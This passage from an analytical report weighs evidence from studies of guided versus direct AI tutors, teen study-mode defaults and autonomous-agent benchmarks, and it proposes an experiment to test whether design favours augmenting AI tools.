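| | Optional guided tools | Unrestricted assistant |
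|---|---|---|
| Mainly sought answers | 66.5% | 92.0% |
| Mainly explored the subject | 15.5% | 2.0% |
| Mixed | 18.0% | 6.0% |

Students explored more with the guided tools, but the courses also differed, so the tools may not be the reason. Even with guidance, two-thirds of conversations were mainly about getting answers. Students also used the optional tools mostly under pressure, with each tool's busiest week accounting for 41% to 60% of its use over the semester.

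Two of those tools served the same biochemistry course. One usually asked guiding questions but gave answers when students pressed for them. The other was supposed to ask only questions until students showed they understood. On a scale from 0 to 1, students' resistance to guidance averaged 0.16 with the flexible tool and 0.33 with the strict one. But the strict tool came later in the course, when students were probably more tired and had exams approaching, and it covered different material.

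Eastwood and colleagues made a fairer comparison by randomly assigning 132 programming students to one of four tutors. Two tutors asked only guiding questions, and the other two gave brief, direct explanations without complete code. In each pair, one tutor could see the problem and the student's current code, while the other could see only the conversation.

| Tutor | Students | Helped me complete the tasks (1–5) | Messages per problem |
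|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, saw the problem and code | 37 | 4.27 | 4.1 |
| Direct, saw only the conversation | 32 | 4.16 | 4.7 |
| Socratic, saw the problem and code | 30 | 3.53 | 5.1 |
| Socratic, saw only the conversation | 33 | 4.12 | 11.1 |

Students thought the Socratic tutor with full information helped them least. Seven of its 30 users (23%) used another chatbot, compared with 13 of the other 102 students (13%). That difference could be due to chance. Of the 20 students who used another chatbot, 17 said the assigned tutor's guidance was inadequate. One complained that the tutor kept answering questions with more questions.

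The students who used the Socratic tutor with full information also gave the fewest fully correct explanations of a bug they had fixed, though again the difference was not significant. The experiment therefore gives no sign that the extra frustration had any benefit. But nearly everyone completed all three tasks, and the researchers tested understanding with a single question right afterward, so they could easily have missed an improvement in learning.

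### Defaults and institutional buyers

If users seldom choose a design, others, such as parents or schools, may choose it for them. But when OpenAI launched study mode, it gave parents and school administrators no way to lock students into it, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI launches Study Mode in ChatGPT*. An OpenAI executive said the company might explore such controls later.

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI introduced features that direct teenagers to ChatGPT's study mode. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version that applies automatically to users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the company's software estimates to be under 18. If a teenager seems to be looking for a shortcut on an assignment, a homework reminder can redirect them to study mode. Teenagers or their parents can also choose hours when study mode is on by default.

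ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users, according to OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* (2026), so even a default limited to teenagers probably reaches far more students than any course tutor. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in October that users with access to the teen version sent more messages about education and used tools such as study mode. The start of the school year may explain some of that increase, and the statement doesn't show how often teenagers went elsewhere for answers.

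Laura Yeager, an elementary school principal interviewed by Weldon, asked the teen version for a study guide to *Of Mice and Men* and instead received questions about the characters and events. Yeager approved, but she expects teenagers who want shortcuts to find them in the many other AI programs available. If one product is restricted, determined users may mainly switch to a less restricted one.

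Schools can restrict the tools they provide. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) describes a course assistant with a separate homework mode. If students asked a homework question in another mode, the software detected it and prompted them to switch, so that they couldn't get a direct answer. About 54% of all conversations were in homework mode, so students evidently kept using the assistant for homework despite the restriction. That doesn't show whether they also used other chatbots or learned more.

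Schools have a clear reason to buy augmenting tools, because they want students to be able to do the work themselves. An autonomous product that completes a student's assignment doesn't serve that goal, however well it does so. This is the clearest case in which design can favor augmenting products, and it holds even if students are less accurate than the AI.

A hospital wants the right diagnosis, so its choice between an augmenting tool and an autonomous one is less obvious. It might require a doctor's judgment because someone must take responsibility, because patients expect it, or because the doctor knows things that aren't in the record. Such a requirement would rule out a fully autonomous product, however accurate. Augmenting tools would then have an advantage because of the requirement, not because of the quality of their interfaces.

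Requiring human judgment also doesn't ensure that the judgment is good. The cheapest compliant product might show the AI's recommendation above an "Approve" button. A buyer who wants doctors to improve on the AI's recommendations would have to test whether doctors using the product catch the AI's errors and accept its good advice, and buy it only if they do.

### A one-time gain against continuing progress

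The Remote Labor Index shows how quickly autonomous AI can improve. It measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

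A new interface usually brings one gain, and then its designers need another idea. Percentage points on different tests aren't comparable, so it would be wrong to set those 39 points directly against, say, the 10 points that people gained from reading debates. Augmenting products also benefit from better models. How long a design keeps an augmenting product ahead depends on how much faster the autonomous product improves:

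extra time ahead = gain from the design / (autonomous product's monthly gain − augmenting product's monthly gain)

Suppose a design adds six points to an augmenting product's performance, and better models add three points a month to the autonomous product but only one to the augmenting product. The autonomous product's faster improvement then offsets the gain from design in three months. If better models add 2.5 points a month to the augmenting product, this takes a year. If both products improve equally fast, it never happens. The Remote Labor Index can't show which of these cases is realistic, because it tests agents working alone and not freelancers who use AI.

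The same scores also suggest why human judgment may have become more valuable on this kind of work. Suppose a client has to accept or reject all of an agent's projects without looking at them. If the agent succeeds 2.5% of the time, rejecting everything is wrong for only 2.5% of projects, so checking adds little. At 41.3%, rejecting everything discards the 41.3% of projects that are good, and accepting everything lets through the 58.7% that are bad. A client who could tell good projects from bad would avoid up to 41.3% of projects being misjudged, compared with rejecting everything. At 97%, accepting everything is wrong for only 3% of projects, so checking adds little once more.

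By this reasoning, the possible benefit from helping people tell good work from bad rises until the AI succeeds half the time, then falls. It could be near its peak for freelance projects but already small for easy factual questions. Autonomous agents may get some of that benefit too, because a developer can have another model review the work before the client sees it.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

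To find out whether design favors augmenting tools, researchers would have to vary both the design and the model in the same experiment and include an autonomous version. Few of the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis even allowed a comparison with the AI alone.

The experiment could work like this:

1. Choose realistic tasks with answers that experts can score, including some where the user has relevant knowledge of their own.
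2. Choose an older and a newer model from the same company.
3. Randomly assign people to one model, with either an ordinary interface or the new design. Have another group work without AI.
4. Have each model do the same tasks alone, once in its ordinary form and once with whatever parts of the design an agent can use, such as a confidence check or a second model's criticism.
5. Compare accuracy, the harm done by mistakes, and the time and money spent. Then test everyone without AI, immediately and a few weeks later.

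Suppose the accuracy scores came out as follows.

| Invented results | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Person with ordinary interface | 70% | 80% |
| Person with new design | 76% | 82% |
| AI alone, ordinary form | 68% | 88% |
| AI alone, adapted design | 70% | 91% |

On the older model, the design adds six points for people and two for the AI alone, a differential edge of four points. On the newer model, it adds two points for people and three for the AI alone, an edge of −1. The design still helps people on the newer model, but less than it did on the older one and less than it helps the autonomous product. The best augmenting product goes from leading by six points to trailing by nine. If the design had added six points for people on both models and nothing for the AI alone, the results would support the claim in all three senses, at least for that task and those models.

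When researchers compare people using an AI tool with the AI working alone, they should give both the same written information and let the AI working alone ask questions if a real product could. Otherwise, they might credit the tool's design with an advantage that comes from giving the person more information. Some of the user's knowledge may never be written down, so researchers should also include cases where the AI has to ask for it.

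Researchers should also use the models' real answers, without adding or selecting for errors. Many earlier experiments used an AI that was wrong half the time, which makes overreliance easier to measure but hides the effect of a more accurate model. The disadvantage of using real answers is that if the newer model is right 97% of the time, a person who answers 40 questions will see only about one wrong answer.

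The experiment would need many people. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, researchers need about 90 people in each of two groups, or 180 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect of a design on one model at the usual threshold for statistical significance. For the same chance of detecting that the effect is five points smaller on a newer model, they need about 180 people in each of four groups, or 720 in total, because the estimates of both effects are uncertain. The group without AI would add to that number. The autonomous versions need no participants, but researchers should run them several times because a model's answers can vary.

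After the main test, the researchers could give people more tasks over several weeks and let them turn the design off. The physics students' behavior suggests that ratings are a poor guide to whether people would leave it on. If most people turned it off, its average effect in a real product would be much smaller than its effect when people had to use it. The researchers could also randomly vary whether the design starts on or off, to see how much its use depends on the default.
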